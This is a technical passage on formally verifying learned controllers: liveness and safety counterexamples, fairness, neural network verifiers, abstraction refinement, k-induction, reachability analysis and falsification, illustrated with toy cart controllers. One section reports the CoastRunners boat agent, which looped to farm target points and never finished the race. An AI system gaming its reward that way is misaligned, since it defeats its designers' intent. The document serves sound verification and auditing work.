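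A run can also violate liveness without repeating a state. Beyer and colleagues give a faulty version of the adding procedure in which y stops falling at 1, so the loop never ends and x grows forever. Their liveness witnesses consist of a finite prefix and an invariant, a condition that keeps holding and shows that the run never leaves the loop. Controller A needs the same kind of argument because its positions never repeat.

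### Fairness, and a robot behind a door

If the environment has choices, a recurring state shows only that the loop *can* repeat. For example, if all of controller C's commands get lost, the cart stays at 2 forever. This trace is a lasso, but the controller is not at fault. A fairness assumption excludes such traces, and the two standard ones differ in how strongly they constrain the environment.

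Suppose a robot must reach a room behind a closed door. Someone on the other side can open the door, but only while the robot is standing in front of it.

- *Weak fairness*: if opening the door stays possible from some moment on, someone opens it infinitely often. In symbols, F G possible → G F opened.
- *Strong fairness*: if opening the door is possible infinitely often, even with interruptions, someone opens it infinitely often. In symbols, G F possible → G F opened.

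| What happens for ever | Weak fairness | Strong fairness |
|---|---|---|
| The robot waits at the door, and nobody opens it | excludes the loop | excludes the loop |
| The robot drives up, backs away and drives up again, and nobody opens the door | allows the loop | excludes the loop |
| The robot stays in a far corner | allows the loop | allows the loop |
| Someone keeps opening the door, and the robot turns away each time | allows the loop | allows the loop |

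A loop counts against the controller if the fairness assumption allows it, which can be checked in one pass through the lasso's loop. Under weak fairness, the loop must contain a step at which someone opens the door or at which opening it is impossible. Under strong fairness, the loop must contain a step at which someone opens the door, unless opening it is impossible at every step. Schuppan and Biere include weak fairness constraints in their definition of a counterexample, so a counterexample must be a fair path.

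The robot that keeps backing away is the hard case, because blame depends on how long it waits. If it leaves after a second, a person has little chance to react and the policy is plainly at fault, but assuming strong fairness would exclude the loop as a counterexample. If it waits for a minute each time, the person is more to blame. An auditor can keep this judgement visible by checking under weak fairness first and then listing separately the loops that only strong fairness excludes.

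### Why time-outs and low returns are not enough

An episode that times out refutes only the claim that the controller meets the deadline. König and colleagues also study a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. Of the start regions for which they had no proof, 98.6% contained a concrete episode that missed this deadline. Those episodes don't show whether the car would have got out later, for example at step 250. With controller D, the cart always docks, but for any time limit there is a start from which it docks too late.

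A low return is weaker still, because it doesn't even show which kind of failure occurred. Take the cart's reward of +10 for docking, −10 for touching the wall and −0.1 for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.99:

- A cart that never docks gets −0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −10.
- A cart that hits the wall after k ordinary steps gets −10(1 − 0.99ᵏ) − 10 × 0.99ᵏ, which is also −10, whatever k is.
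- A cart that docks after k ordinary steps gets −10 + 20 × 0.99ᵏ.

With k = 459, docking earns about −9.8, so a late success is almost indistinguishable from either failure. This is because the rewards after the first n steps together carry 0.99ⁿ of the total weight, which is below 1% when n = 459.

Discounting can also change which policy is best. Suppose a shortcut reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a trap, while a detour always arrives after 20 steps. If the only reward is 1 on arrival, discounted by 0.99 per step, the shortcut is worth 0.89 and the detour 0.82, although the detour is more likely to reach the goal. A discount factor closer to 1 would fix this example, but *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no translation of "reach the goal" into discounted reward preserves optimality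 in general.

### The boat that never finished

A loop can even earn a high return. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

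The boat succeeded on score but violated the liveness property F finish, and its circling is the loop an auditor would want to see. The video alone wouldn't meet the standard above, because the score keeps rising and so the complete game state does not recur. The auditor would also need an argument that the score doesn't affect what the boat does next.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the behaviour to the reward for targets, which made circling the optimal policy. Rewards for intermediate steps avoid this problem if they are *potential-based*, meaning that each state has a fixed value and the reward for a move is the new state's value minus the old one's. Apart from discounting, these rewards sum to zero around a loop. This suggests also requesting the reward collected in the loop with a liveness counterexample. If circling earns more reward than finishing, retraining on the same reward will probably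 bring the loop back.

### What training can guarantee

A developer might offer a guarantee about the training algorithm instead of evidence about the policy. Yang and colleagues proved that, in an unknown environment, such guarantees exist only for requirements that can be decided within a fixed number of steps. This excludes both "never touch the wall" and "eventually dock".

Later work gets around the theorem by assuming more about the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, give the learner a *recurrence time* T. With probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some inescapable set twice, and so shows how the run will behave for ever. If p is the smallest non-zero transition probability and n the number of states, then

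T ≤ 2n · log(ε/2) / log(1 − pⁿ)

With three states, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 22,000 steps. With ten states, it exceeds 700 billion, although the true recurrence time can be far shorter.

Palasamudram and colleagues give an algorithm that doesn't need to know p. It works in stages, halving both its guess for p and the permitted error each time. With probability 1, it outputs only optimal policies from some stage on. But that stage depends on properties of the unknown environment, so an observer can't tell whether training has reached it. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) finds that the learner must also identify the sets of states where a run can stay for ever, a difficulty that learning from average reward doesn't have. An auditor with a frozen policy and a model can look for those sets directly.

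### What a monitor can refute

A runtime monitor is a program that reads the trace while the controller runs. It can refute "never touch the wall" at the moment of contact, but can never confirm it. Once the controller docks, the monitor can confirm "eventually dock", but no finite trace lets it refute that requirement. It can neither confirm nor refute "answer every request", because any finite trace can continue in a way that satisfies the requirement or in a way that violates it.

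Properties that mix safety and liveness are partly monitorable. A monitor for "keep the request in force until the grant comes" catches a request that lapses early but misses a grant that never comes. *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability* proves that deciding whether a formula has any bad prefix takes exponential memory in the worst case, whereas polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a formula is a safety property.

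In practice, engineers add a timer. A timeout shows that the controller missed a deadline, but determining whether it is stuck forever requires a model of the system.

### Why safety evidence alone rewards inaction

Controller A passes every safety test because the cart never gets past 1. Controller C does its job and stops the cart between 0.2 and 0.5. An auditor who ranked controllers by how far the cart stays from the wall would prefer A, and would prefer it more strongly with every added allowance for sensor error.

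*An introduction to model checking* checks that a lift never leaves the legal range of floors and never passes a floor with a pending request. A lift that never moves satisfies both safety conditions. Only the liveness requirement, that every request eventually gets served, rules it out.

Safety and liveness should be judged on the same policy, as Mandal and colleagues do with their reach-while-avoid task. Separate reports on two versions of a policy don't show that either version meets both requirements, because retraining a cart to avoid collisions may also make it stay away from the dock.

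### The checklist

"Established" below means that verifiers already work this way in the field named. "Inference" marks a demand that follows from the arguments above but is not yet standard in audits of learned controllers. The loop demands apply to deterministic systems whose states can recur. Systems with randomness or with traces that never repeat need other evidence.

| Failure | What to demand | Standing |
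|---|---|---|
| Safety | The exact initial state and every disturbance | Established for software (Beyer and colleagues); inference as a standard for controllers |
| Safety | The recorded actions, checked against the policy | Inference |
| Safety | A finite trace that reaches the violation on replay | Established for software; König and colleagues did this for two learned policies |
| Safety | The first violating step, with a reason if it is not obvious | Established in model checking (Kupferman and Vardi) |
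| Safety | The point of no return | Established as a definition; inference as a routine demand |
| Liveness | A stem from a permitted start and a loop without the goal | Established for finite systems |
| Liveness | Exact recurrence of the whole state, including the policy's memory | Established for finite systems; inference for neural policies |
| Liveness | A loop in which the environment behaves fairly | Established in model checking (Schuppan and Biere); inference when people are part of the environment |
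| Liveness | The reward collected in the loop | Inference |
| Both | Safety and liveness results for the same frozen policy | Mandal and colleagues did this for a learned spacecraft controller; inference as a general rule |

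## Building the model of the controller and its environment

To find failures before they appear in a log, a verifier needs a model of the closed loop, a mathematical description that a program can search. The modeler has to choose the state variables, specify which states can follow which, bound the disturbances and fix the set of initial states.

### The four choices

Controller C moves the cart by −0.3 at each step while the cart's position x is above 0.5, and otherwise does not move it. The only state variable is x, and the initial set is 1 < x ≤ 2. The *transition relation* contains every pair (x, x′) such that the cart can be at x now and at x′ one step later. Without disturbances, each x has exactly one successor, x + π(x), where π(x) is the controller's move at x.

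Real carts don't move exactly as commanded. Suppose measurements show that a command of −0.3 moves this one by anything from −0.25 to −0.35. There are at least two ways to put that into the transition relation:

- Slipping wheels: x′ = x + (1 + d)·π(x), with d between −1/6 and 1/6.
- A draught: x′ = x + π(x) + d, with d between −0.05 and 0.05.

The two relations agree while the cart is driving but differ once it has docked. Under the first, the cart stays in the dock because slipping wheels don't affect a stopped cart, so controller C is safe. Under the second, the draught can push a parked cart by 0.05 at every step, so a cart parked at 0.2 can reach the wall in four steps. The verifier's result would be correct for each relation, so someone has to find out which one describes the cart, and driving tests alone won't show it.

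The length of a time step matters too, because a system can enter a forbidden state between two steps and return to a permitted one by the second. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) therefore computes both the set of states the system can be in at the end of each step and the set of all states it can pass through on the way.

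### When the state is the network's input

Neural networks help to control the Internet, even though nobody can write down its state. One of them, Aurora, decides how fast a computer should send data. Sending too fast congests the network and loses data, while sending too slowly wastes capacity.

The verification tool whiRL deals with this by taking the network's input as the state. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes its second version and applies it to Aurora. Aurora's input consists of 30 numbers, three for each of its last ten decisions. They measure how the delay is changing, how the delay compares with the lowest seen so far, and how the sending rate compares with the rate at which data arrives. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. The state also records this output, because the requirements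 refer to it.

The input is a *sliding window* over the recent past. At each step, the three oldest statistics drop out and three new ones come in. If the window covered three decisions instead of ten, the state (v₁, v₂, v₃) could only lead to a state of the form (v₂, v₃, v₄). The transition relation enforces this overlap, which leaves the solver much less to search. Five successive Aurora states contain 14 different sets of statistics, or 42 numbers, whereas five unrelated inputs would contain 150.

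The initial set contains every state, since a congestion controller should recover from any situation. The new statistics are harder to model. If the model leaves them unconstrained, the environment can respond in ways that no real network would, such as perfect delivery immediately after a collapse. A proof in such a model is stronger because it covers every real response and many impossible ones, but a counterexample is weaker evidence because it may depend on an impossible response.

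Bounds on the environment reduce this problem, but they also narrow what a proof covers. Pensieve is a neural network that picks the resolution of streamed video. Amir and colleagues proved that it lowers the resolution in poor conditions before the download ends, assuming that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. The proof doesn't cover a connection on which a piece takes 20 seconds.

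### How a network verifier answers a query

The user gives a network verifier a network N, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, where Q describes the *opposite* of the desired behaviour. The verifier either finds an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold, or proves that there is none. Solvers call the first answer SAT, for "satisfiable", and the second UNSAT. UNSAT therefore means that the network behaves as desired on every input that satisfies P.

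Amir and colleagues explain this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, and two ReLU neurons:

p = 2a + 5b + 1

q = −4a + b − 2

N(a, b) = 3·ReLU(p) − ReLU(q)

The property to check is that the output N is always greater than 5, so Q is N ≤ 5. The answer is SAT because when a = 0 and b = −1, both p and q are negative and the output is 0.

Proving that no violation exists takes more work. Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the output must never fall below −2.5, so Q is N < −2.5. Each neuron is either active, passing on a positive value, or inactive. This gives four cases, and in each one N is a linear formula.

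| p | q | Output | Can it be below −2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | No |
| active | inactive | 3p | No, because it is positive |
| inactive | active | −q | No. This needs q > 2.5 and therefore b > 0.5, but then p > 1.5, so p is active |
| active | active | 3p − q | No. This also needs b > 0.5, but then 3p > 4.5 while q is at most 3 |

The table proves that the answer is UNSAT. If the limit were −1.5, the verifier could return a = −1 and b = 0, where the output is −2.

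A *complete* solver works in roughly this way and always reaches an answer given enough time, but the number of cases doubles with every neuron. Aurora has 48 hidden neurons, so it has up to 2⁴⁸ cases, or about 280 trillion. Solvers rule out most of them in bulk, but the problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

*Bound propagation* avoids the cases by propagating ranges through the network. Here p lies between −6 and 8, and q between −7 and 3. The smallest possible 3·ReLU(p) is 0 and the largest possible ReLU(q) is 3, so the output is at least −3. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the required bound of −2.5, because it combines an inactive p with q = 3, and no input produces both.

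There are two remedies, and leading tools use both. The first is to keep track of how the neurons depend on the inputs, by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines for a neuron whose value z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

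The tool can choose α to get the best bound. For the small network, α = 0.02 raises the bound from −3 to −2.76, which is closer to the true minimum of −2.2 but still doesn't settle the question.

The second remedy is to split the inputs and bound each piece separately, which is called branch-and-bound. Even the crude ranges are then enough:

- For b between −1 and 0, q is at most 2, so the output is at least −2.
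- For b between 0 and 0.5, q is at most 2.5, so the output is at least −2.5.
- For b between 0.5 and 1, p is at least 1.5, so the output is at least 4.5 − 3 = 1.5.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, can bound tens of thousands of such pieces at once on a graphics processor. It first searches for a violation by following gradients, then tries a single pass of bounds, and splits only if both fail. If time runs out, it returns "unknown", which is neither a violation nor a proof.

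Bound propagation can also become complete with enough splitting, so the two families overlap. In the benchmarks Marzari and colleagues report, bound propagation outperforms exact solvers as the number of queries about a policy grows. To find a concrete counterexample for debugging, they still recommend solvers that search for satisfying inputs.

### What sizes the tools handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the best guide to what network verifiers can do. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list benchmark networks ranging from 275 parameters, for a flying-robot problem, to 138 million, for an image classifier. These are the sizes of the networks people submitted, and a tool may solve only some of the queries on a network, or none.

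The networks most closely related to control are small. The best-known benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify them, some queries took days and some never finished. The 2025 verification competition allowed 116 seconds per query.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify because their operations are not piecewise linear. Progress on them is recent and uneven. The results of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) include at least a dozen queries about small vision transformers that only one tool could prove, and it needed less than 1.5 seconds for each.

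The competition's rules also suit an auditor. When tools disagree, any tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. In one benchmark, every query has a well-hidden violation, so a tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug, which matters when a proof relies on that tool alone.

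### One decision or many steps

The computation needed to verify a controller depends on more than the size of its network, because the verifier may need to follow the network through many decisions. Marzari and colleagues call methods that do this "multi-step" and methods that check single decisions "step-wise". In their July 2026 comparison, they mark only three entries as multi-step. Two of these give probabilistic guarantees, and the third verifies learned Lyapunov functions, which measure how far a system is from its target and must decrease as the system runs.

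A step-wise tool can still do part of a multi-step verification. whiRL joins one copy of the policy for each time step into a single large network, then sends queries about that network to Marabou, a solver that the survey lists as step-wise. This lets a verifier check traces as well as single decisions, but the running time can grow exponentially with the number of copies.

Controller B, which moves the cart by −0.6 while x is above 0.5, shows why the extra steps are worth checking. A verifier that checks one decision from every starting position, 1 < x ≤ 2, finds that the cart always ends up beyond x = 0.4, clear of the wall. With two copies of the policy, it finds that the cart hits the wall from every start with 1.1 < x ≤ 1.2. With three copies, it also finds the crashes from every start with 1.7 < x ≤ 1.8, including the run from 1.75. In total, the cart hits the wall from a fifth of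 the starting positions.

Checking single decisions from *every* position, including those the cart reaches later, catches the bad move at 0.55, but it can also raise false alarms. If the cart only ever starts with 1.8 < x ≤ 2, it always docks safely and never comes near 0.55, yet the check still reports the move there. Identifying which decisions matter requires determining which states the loop can reach, and a step-wise check doesn't do that.

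### Cells, and counterexamples that aren't real

Joining copies of the network covers only as many steps as there are copies. To cover runs of any length, a verifier can divide the states into finitely many cells and treat each cell as one abstract state. It draws an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first might lead to some state in the second. Every real run then follows a path of arrows, so if no path violates the requirement, no real run does. Classical model checking can search for a violating path because the number of cells is finite.

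Some paths in the model match no real run. For example, suppose controller C runs without disturbances and the model has three cells, 0 < x ≤ 1, 1 < x ≤ 2, and the wall. To draw the arrows from the first cell, the verifier bounds the policy's displacement there between −0.3 and 0, then applies every displacement in that range to every position in the cell. The results range from just above −0.3 up to 1, so the verifier draws an arrow to the wall, and the model checker reports a collision.

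That is a *spurious counterexample*. To reach the wall, the cart would have to move by −0.3 from a position of 0.3 or less, but controller C stops moving the cart at 0.5.

*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, or CEGAR, uses such false alarms to improve the cells:

1. Model-check the abstract system. If no path violates the requirement, stop, because the proof carries over to the original.
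2. Otherwise, try to follow the reported path in the original system.
3. If a real run follows it, stop and report the violation.
4. If none does, split a cell so that this path disappears, and start again.

One split is enough to prove that the cart is safe. Cutting the first cell in half at 0.5 gives a lower half in which the cart stands still and an upper half from which it moves to a position between 0.2 and 0.7. No arrow leads to the wall any more, so controller C is safe for runs of any length. We still can't use the new cells to prove that the cart docks, because an abstract run could follow the arrow from 1 < x ≤ 2 back to itself forever.

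The splitting must end if there are finitely many states, since a cell with a single state can't be split further, but it may never end if the states are real-valued.

An abstraction can also leave out variables. whiRL 2.0 lets the user drop input fields that seem irrelevant to a requirement. If the requirement holds whatever those fields contain, it holds for the full network, and the policy doesn't need those fields to satisfy it. If the tool finds a violation, dropping the fields may have made it possible, so the tool returns to the full query.

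### Training a policy on cells

The cart's false alarm arose because one cell contained positions with different actions. A typical neural policy can give every state in a cell a slightly different action, so the verifier has to estimate the actions as well as the motion, and each error enlarges the other. Tian and colleagues measured these errors on a system with two state variables, using an existing tool, Polar. From the third step to the fourth, the margin of error on the network's action grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, while the margin on the motion grew only from ±0.17 to ±0.46.

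If every state in a cell had the same action, the first kind of error would disappear. One way to do this is to replace the network after training. Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, run the trained network on five random states from each cell. If at least four of the actions agree, they assign that action to the whole cell. Otherwise they sample again. For continuous actions, they take the average. An ordinary model checker can then check the result.

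The method worked on a car that must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The checker proved both a safety and a liveness property over 1.2 million cells in about 45 minutes, though the initial set was tiny, with positions between −0.5 and −0.4999. On a pendulum, a liveness property failed only because the abstraction had added paths. On a cart attached to a spring, the researchers stopped at a million cells, which was enough to guarantee safety for only 24 steps. All these results concern the extracted policy, so anyone who deploys the original network instead has no proof.

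The other way is to train on cells from the beginning. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) did this for four standard control problems and proposed, as future work, using counterexamples to guide the training. The tool Trainify (2022) implemented this. Its networks have two inputs for each state variable, the lower and upper ends of the cell's range, so they give the same output for every state in a cell.

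Training, model checking and splitting then alternate. To build the abstract system, Trainify computes the network's action for each cell, computes a box that contains every possible next state, and adds a transition to each cell that the box overlaps. In the valley example, the cell with positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02 leads to a box with positions from 0 to 0.22 and speeds from −0.0035 to 0.0165. If the check fails, Trainify splits the cells that caused the failure, only along the variables that appear in the requirement, and resumes training.

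Trainify skips the second step of CEGAR, which checks whether a counterexample is real, because the abstract path doesn't show which exact starting state to try. It splits the cell anyway, which adds rounds of training. This is reasonable for a developer who wants a policy that passes, but less useful to an auditor, who needs to know whether the failure was real.

On six control tasks, every policy that Trainify produced met all its requirements and earned rewards close to those of conventionally trained policies. The verifier Verisig 2.0 could prove only 8 of 16 cases for conventionally trained policies on the same tasks.

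Tian and colleagues extended the idea in BBReach, which builds the cells into the network as an extra first layer. BBReach cuts a box of states along the cell boundaries, runs the network once per piece to get an action, moves each piece, and merges neighbouring pieces to limit their number. It works with networks of any size or type because it uses only the network's actions. In one of the paper's tasks, Polar and Verisig 2.0 both stopped before the goal because their estimates had grown too large, while BBReach completed the proof.

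The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. BBReach's seven tasks had between two and six variables, but splitting each of Aurora's 30 inputs into just two ranges would produce over a billion cells. The policy must also have been trained or extracted to work with cells, so an auditor who receives an ordinary frozen network has to use network verifiers, which give looser estimates.

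### Where the model ends

A counterexample from a model is a prediction that needs to be tested. Once the policy has reproduced the reported actions, the next test is to run a simulator from the reported state with the reported disturbances. If the simulated run differs from the predicted one, the model or the simulator is wrong, and the first step where the two runs differ shows where to look for the error.

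Hardware is the last test and the hardest to control. An engineer can place the cart at 1.75 but can't reproduce a particular gust of wind, so a hardware run without a failure is only weak evidence against the counterexample. A failure on hardware confirms the counterexample, however crude the model was.

A proof can't be tested this way, because no number of successful runs can confirm it. It also covers only the modelled environment. On a wet floor where every command of −0.3 moves the cart by −0.6, controller C behaves exactly like controller B and hits the wall from 1.75, even though the proof for controller C is still correct for the modelled floor.

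Researchers disagree about how much this matters for learned systems. Manganaris and colleagues see formal methods as a promising way to make learned robot policies reliable enough for real use. The best argument for their view is that a proof replaces a vague worry with a specific limit. For example, a proof shows that controller C never hits the wall as long as no single command moves the cart by more than 0.5. A thousand successful runs on a dry floor would not have revealed that limit. With it, an engineer can measure how far commands move the cart on any floor, and a monitor can check for violations during operation.

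Marzari and colleagues are more cautious. Most methods assume that the dynamics are known or closely approximated, while real systems face inaccurate models, disturbances and conditions that change over time. They treat as an open question whether a guarantee should cover the policy, the closed loop or a whole set of possible environments. The cart example also makes the optimistic case look easier than it is, because a single number describes the cart's environment. Manganaris and colleagues want guarantees for household robots too, but nobody can write down a transition relation that describes how a toddler behaves. Bounds wide enough to be certainly true can let the environment defeat any controller, and a proof that uses narrower bounds depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

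Both sides can accept the mathematics, but they disagree about how often someone can state bounds that are true and still tight enough to prove anything. Engineers can often measure such bounds for wheels, thrusters and motors, but mostly can't for people. This favours proofs about limited parts of a system, such as "the robot stops within half a metre when commanded to stop", over proofs that the robot will never hurt anyone.

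## Searching for safety violations

A verifier with a model of the closed loop can search it for safety violations in three main ways.

| Search | How it works | When to choose it | What it proves if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | A solver looks for any run of up to k steps that violates the requirement | The network is small and a violation would take only a few steps | There is no violation within k steps |
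| Reachability analysis | A tool pushes whole sets of states forward through the loop | The auditor needs a proof for every start and disturbance | There is no violation within the steps covered, or ever if the reachable set closes on itself |
| Falsification | An optimiser steers simulations towards a violation | The system is too large for the other two, or only a simulator is available | Nothing |

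Controller B is simple enough to solve by hand, which gives a correct answer to compare with each search. It moves the cart by −0.6 while x is above 0.5 and otherwise leaves it where it is. To hit the wall on step k, the cart must still be above 0.5 after k − 1 moves, and at 0 or below after k moves:

x₀ − 0.6(k − 1) > 0.5 and x₀ − 0.6k ≤ 0

Together these give 0.6k − 0.1 < x₀ ≤ 0.6k. Setting k = 2 and k = 3 gives the two ranges of failing starts from the previous section, 1.1 < x₀ ≤ 1.2 and 1.7 < x₀ ≤ 1.8, which make up 20% of the starting interval, 1 < x₀ ≤ 2. Every other k gives a range outside that interval, so no other starts fail.

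### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking turns the search into one query. Let I(x) mean that x is a permitted start, T(x, x′) that the system can go from x to x′ in one step, and Bad(x) that x violates the requirement. The solver looks for states x₀ to xₖ that satisfy

I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (Bad(x₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(xₖ))

Each T contains a copy of the policy and a copy of the environment, so the query contains k copies of each. The verifier usually starts with k = 1 and increases it until the solver finds a violation or runs out of time.

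For controller B, the solver finds no violation at k = 1. At k = 2 it returns a single run, such as 1.15, 0.55, −0.05, not the whole range of bad starts. To look for other bad starts, the verifier can exclude those between 1.1 and 1.2 and run the solver again. The solver then finds a run that starts near 1.75 at k = 3, which an engineer who stopped at the first counterexample would miss.

With both ranges excluded, the solver finds no collision at k = 4, but this search doesn't cover the fifth step. The formula above rules out a collision there, but we have that formula only because controller B is simple enough to solve for every k at once.

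Solving time can grow exponentially with k, which limits how many steps solvers can check. One copy of the congestion controller Aurora has up to 2⁴⁸ cases, so two copies have up to 2⁹⁶, and five have up to 2²⁴⁰, or about 10⁷². Amir and colleagues proved one property of Aurora with k = 2 in a few seconds and another with k = 5 in about 4.5 hours. The properties differed, so k may explain only part of the difference in time.

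### From k steps to every step

*k-induction* can sometimes prove that a system is safe for ever, using two queries of this kind:

- The base case checks that no permitted start leads to a bad state among the first k states of a run.
- The step case checks that no sequence of k good states, starting anywhere, can lead to a bad state on the next step.

The solver tries to refute the step case by satisfying

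¬Bad(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ ¬Bad(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬Bad(xₖ₋₁) ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ Bad(xₖ)

If neither query has a solution, the system is safe. The base case covers the first k states, and every later state follows k good ones, so the step case covers it.

Controller C, which moves the cart by −0.3 while x is above 0.5, passes with k = 1. A cart above 0.5 moves to a position above 0.2, and any other cart does not move, so no good position leads to the wall.

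Controller B is also safe if the cart only starts with 1.8 < x ≤ 2, because the cart then stops between 0 and 0.2. But with k = 1, the step case returns the move from 0.55 to −0.05 as a counterexample. The cart never reaches 0.55 from those starts, so this move does not violate the requirement. It shows only that knowing the cart has not hit the wall yet does not rule out a collision on the next step. When the verifier has not determined whether a state like 0.55 is reachable, the result is inconclusive.

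Increasing k may help, because a counterexample must then begin with a longer run of good states. Here k = 2 still gives the counterexample 1.15, 0.55, −0.05, and k = 3 gives 1.75, 1.15, 0.55, −0.05. If the model allows any positive position, there is always an earlier position to add, so no k is large enough. If the verifier also assumes that the track is only 2 units long, k = 4 completes the proof, because the cart would have to start between 2.3 and 2.4, past the end of the track.

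For each k, Amir and colleagues' tool, whiRL 2.0, first runs bounded model checking, which may find a real violation, and then k-induction, which may prove that there is none. If neither succeeds, it increases k. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) also implements both methods on top of a network verifier. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) extends k-induction to barrier certificates, functions that separate the reachable states from the unsafe ones.

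### Pushing sets of states forward

Reachability analysis starts with the set of all permitted starts and computes a set that contains every possible next state, then repeats this from the new set. For controller B, the sets are

(1, 2] → (0.4, 1.4] → (−0.1, 0.8]

The last set includes the wall, so the tool reports a possible collision at step 2. The report is correct, but it doesn't identify an unsafe start. To find one, the verifier can split the starting interval into pieces and propagate each piece separately. Ten pieces of width 0.1 give the exact answer, because every start in two of them crashes and every start in the other eight docks. Five pieces of width 0.2 flag 40% of the starts instead of 20%, because each of the two flagged pieces contains both safe and unsafe starts.

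Most tools compute a set slightly larger than the exact set of reachable states. The excess accumulates because the tool must treat every state in the larger set as reachable when it computes the next step.

Controller A, which moves the cart by −0.5·ReLU(x − 1), illustrates one source of excess. Its displacement on the starting interval lies between −0.5 and 0. A tool that doesn't track which displacement goes with which position must allow every combination, including −0.5 at a position just above 1. The tool's next set therefore runs from 0.5 to 2, although the real cart is between 1 and 1.5. The following sets run from 0 to 2 and from −0.5 to 2, so the tool reports a collision at the third step. This counterexample is spurious because the real cart is then between 1 and 1.125 and never goes below 1.

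The shape of the sets also causes errors. Suppose the states form a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool uses only upright boxes. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides √2 times as long. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the tool's box has sides 16 times as long.

Tools reduce the excess by splitting the starting set, using more flexible shapes, or carrying formulas forward instead of plain ranges. For controller A, substituting the policy into the dynamics gives x′ = 0.5x + 0.5 for every x above 1. Applying that formula repeatedly to the starting interval gives the exact set at every step.

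*Closing the Loop* applies this idea to neural networks with nonlinear dynamics. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, joins all the steps into one graph and encloses each nonlinear neuron or term in the dynamics between two linear functions, so the bounds reflect how later states depend on earlier ones. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the range of a state variable or separates a neuron's active and inactive cases. This combines the main strength of bounded model checking, which considers all steps together, with the speed of bound propagation. The paper reports significant improvements over earlier methods.

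Reachability analysis can also prove safety without a time limit. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* certifies a controller for ever if the set at some step lies inside the set at the step before, and no set so far has touched an unsafe state. Controller C's sets are

(1, 2] → (0.7, 1.7] → (0.4, 1.4] → (0.2, 1.1] → (0.2, 0.8]

The last set lies inside the one before it, so from then on the cart can't leave the interval (0.2, 1.1] and never hits the wall. Even if a set touches an unsafe state, the controller may still be safe, as in the false alarm for controller A.

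The search can also run backwards from the unsafe states, as our hand calculation for controller B did. With disturbances, the verifier has to distinguish states that *may* lead to a violation from states that *must*. Suppose a command of −0.6 can move the cart by −0.55 to −0.65. A cart between 0.5 and 0.55 must hit the wall on its next move, while a cart between 0.55 and 0.65 may or may not. A safety proof has to show that the starting states include none that may lead to a violation.

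Working backwards through a neural network is difficult because the verifier has to find all the inputs that could have produced a given output. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) give new algorithms for this in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* and combine them with forward analysis. They report that the combination improves on reachability analysis alone.

### Falsification

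Falsification requires only a simulator. To steer the simulations, the tool needs to know how close each run came to a violation, so it computes a *robustness margin*, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. Manganaris and colleagues describe this measure as part of signal temporal logic, an extension of linear temporal logic to real-valued signals and time intervals. For "always x > 0" over T steps, the margin is the smallest position in the run:

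ρ = min(x₀, x₁, …, x_T)

A margin of exactly zero means that the cart just touches the wall, which our requirement also forbids.

Controller B never moves the cart away from the wall, so the margin is the position where the cart ends up. Starting from 1.5, the margin is 0.3, from 1.4 it is 0.2, and from 1.3 it is 0.1. An optimiser that follows this trend reaches 1.2, where the cart touches the wall, and then 1.15, where the margin is −0.05.

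The same strategy fails from 1.05. The margin there is 0.45 and falls as the start moves down towards 1, so the optimiser moves to that end of the interval and gets stuck at a margin of about 0.4. It misses the bad starts just above 1.1 because the margin rises until 1.1 and then suddenly drops below zero. Random sampling doesn't get stuck, but ten random starts miss both bad ranges with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

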